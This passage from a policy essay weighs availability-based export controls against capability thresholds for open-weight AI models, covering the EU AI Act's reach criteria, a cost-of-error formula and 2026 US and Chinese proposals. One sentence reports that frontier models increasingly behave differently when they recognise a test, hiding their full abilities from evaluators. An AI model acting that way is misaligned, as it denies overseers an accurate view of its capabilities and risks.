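The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a "boiling frog" problem. It proposes that companies or regulators first set a stable level of tolerable risk, then judge each marginal increase against it. OpenAI's researchers raised the same objection later in 2025 when they tested gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues repeat the objection, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold.

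Their own scheme is vulnerable to this problem because the best closed models keep improving. A model well below the frontier in 2028 could be more dangerous than any model available today and still get the lighter treatment. To guard against this, they set "red lines", fixed outcomes they consider unacceptable in areas such as biological and cyber attacks, and would suspend any release that crossed one.

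Defenders of the marginal approach can reasonably answer that, for some risks, society adapts between releases. Once companies have repaired the flaws that one generation of models can find, the next model with the same skill has less to attack, so the increases in risk do not simply multiply. Tse and colleagues include this adaptation in their threshold, which a model crosses when the danger exceeds what society can absorb. The argument works better for software, which a company can repair in days, than for biology, where stockpiling a vaccine may take much longer than training the next model.

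### Measuring equivalence

Officials could compare two encryption products by algorithm and key length, but AI models have no such common measure, and estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary widely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* cites a later figure of about 3 months from Epoch AI's general index. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap for cyberattacks at 4 to 7 months in July 2026.

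The 2024 range is the most troubling for an availability test because whether an equivalent was available depended on the task. On those figures, a year-old closed model would have been seven months behind open models at some tasks and ten months ahead at others.

A supporter can reply that officials do not need precise measurements if they wait until an open model is clearly ahead in every dangerous field. Waiting would deal with noisy scores, but it is harder to allow for models that behave differently when they recognise a test, as Tse and colleagues report frontier models increasingly do. Ordinary tests therefore show only the minimum a model can do, which is a poor basis for deciding that two models are equally dangerous.

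### The price of a mistake

Let *C* be what a control costs, *p* the chance that officials are wrong to think an equivalent is available, *q* the chance that an adversary gets the weights as a result, and *H* the harm that follows. If the control has no other benefit, lifting it is worthwhile when:

*p* × *q* × *H* < *C*

If the developer publishes the weights, *q* is 1, but an adversary still has to steal them if the developer only moves them to servers abroad. The table uses invented figures of $60 million for the cost of the control and 5 per cent for the chance of theft.

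| Harm if an adversary gets the model | Acceptable chance of error, weights published | Acceptable chance of error, weights on foreign servers |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | 10% | Any |
| $6 billion | 1% | 20% |
| $60 billion | 0.1% | 2% |

Wrongly exempting an encryption program probably belonged near the top of the table. Some criminals and foreign officials would have hidden their messages better, but investigators could still have used informants or searched a suspect's computer. Wrongly exempting a model that helped someone start an epidemic would belong at the bottom of the table or well below it, and no official could promise to be right 999 times in 1,000 about a technology this hard to test.

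The last column gives the best defence of the 2025 exemption for weaker closed models. Wrongly exempting one of those models would have done much less harm than wrongly deciding to publish a model's weights. Yet the exclusion for published weights, where mistakes do the most harm, gets less official review than any other part of export law.

### Reach in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats wide distribution as a reason for stricter rules. Developers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as a systemic risk have extra duties. They must test their models (including by simulating attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add other models.

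Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of weights, the training data and computation, capability test results and the number of registered users. The list also includes the model's effect on the EU market "due to its reach", which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Reaching that number counts towards putting a model in the stricter class but does not do so automatically.

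The two laws address different risks. An export official considers how much a refusal would keep from an adversary, which is less when more people already have the item. The Commission is concerned with how many people a faulty model could hurt, so wider availability increases the risk. Tse and colleagues describe how a flaw in one popular base model can spread to all the products that other companies have built on it and cause many of them to fail at once.

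A licence requirement is of little use once everyone has a copy of a model, but testing and incident reports are still useful when the model has a million users. A government could therefore cite a model's popularity as a reason both to exempt it from export licensing and to impose safety duties on its developer.

The EU's measure, the number of registered business users, is easier to apply to closed models. An API provider knows how many businesses have registered, but a company can download open weights from a public site without registering with the developer. The count may therefore be too low for open models, whose flaws are also harder to repair because the developer cannot make companies that downloaded the weights install a corrected version.

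### What each approach concedes

An availability test makes every control temporary, so a government can slow the spread of an ability but cannot plan to withhold it permanently. Recent open models have followed closed ones within a few months.

Classifying by availability also lets the least cautious developer set the limit of American controls. Z.ai first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Waiting like this would delay an American exemption only until another developer released a comparable model. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that Beijing could have stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that Beijing did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Under an availability test, American controls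 would depend partly on Beijing's judgement of that risk.

Exempting a model's weights exempts its harmful abilities along with its useful ones. Officials cannot exempt its ability to translate and still restrict the information it can give about viruses, because both are in the same file. Encryption had a milder version of this problem, since banks and smugglers could use the same program.

The main drawback of capability thresholds is that officials keep controlling technology adversaries already have. Suppose ten closed American models exceed a fixed threshold, and then a foreign developer publishes a model that is better than eight of them in every respect. American developers must still apply for licences to export all ten, but the government keeps some control over the two best models without having to judge what counts as equivalent.

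Availability-based controls and capability thresholds both work best when open models are far behind closed ones. A wide gap lets an availability-based control last for years, and means that few models above a capability threshold have free substitutes. As the gap narrows, availability-based controls expire sooner, and capability thresholds cover more models that people could replace with free ones. The choice between the two approaches matters less than whether anyone checks a dangerous model before its developer publishes it.

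### Proposals for open weights in 2026

Much of the 2026 debate concerns what a government can still do after model weights are published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are out, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one obvious candidate, since the largest open models need a lot of them. Chip controls would do little about small models, which can run on ordinary computers.

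Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that if the government makes developers submit their models for safety review, it must be able to ban the ones that fail, including open ones. The article quotes the reporter Tony Peng making the standard objection, that people share published weights around the world within minutes and that a US ban would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers.

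*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) treats the governance of open weights as a balancing act. It examines what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to run its own technology without depending on others. A ban could reach American hosting companies and businesses but could not remove copies from a criminal's computer, so it would mostly stop the people least likely to cause harm. The best justification for a ban is that it would give developers who want American customers a reason to submit their next model to review before publishing it.

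Commentary published in August by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026), opposed both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It called for better evidence about those risks and for direct action to weaken China's AI developers. If that action worked, it would also slow the open releases that an availability test depends on.

China may itself slow the release of its open-weight models. According to CNAS (2026), the Chinese Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring their public release. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging three-level system. Developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay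 inside China. They add that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights.

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but excludes access through APIs, websites and apps, as well as technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The strictest category depends on a model's training data and whom the technology serves. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence.

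If Beijing adopts both the draft and the three levels, it will use a capability test to decide what a developer may publish, and afterwards an availability test to decide what to stop controlling. Using the tests at different times avoids much of the conflict between them, but only for models that Chinese developers have not yet published.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the October draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open models. The weights already on the internet would stay there, so an American exemption based on them would not shrink. But if Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models, and nobody else published anything as good, newer American models would surpass anything the public could download. An availability test would then keep those models under export controls for longer, without any change in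 American law.
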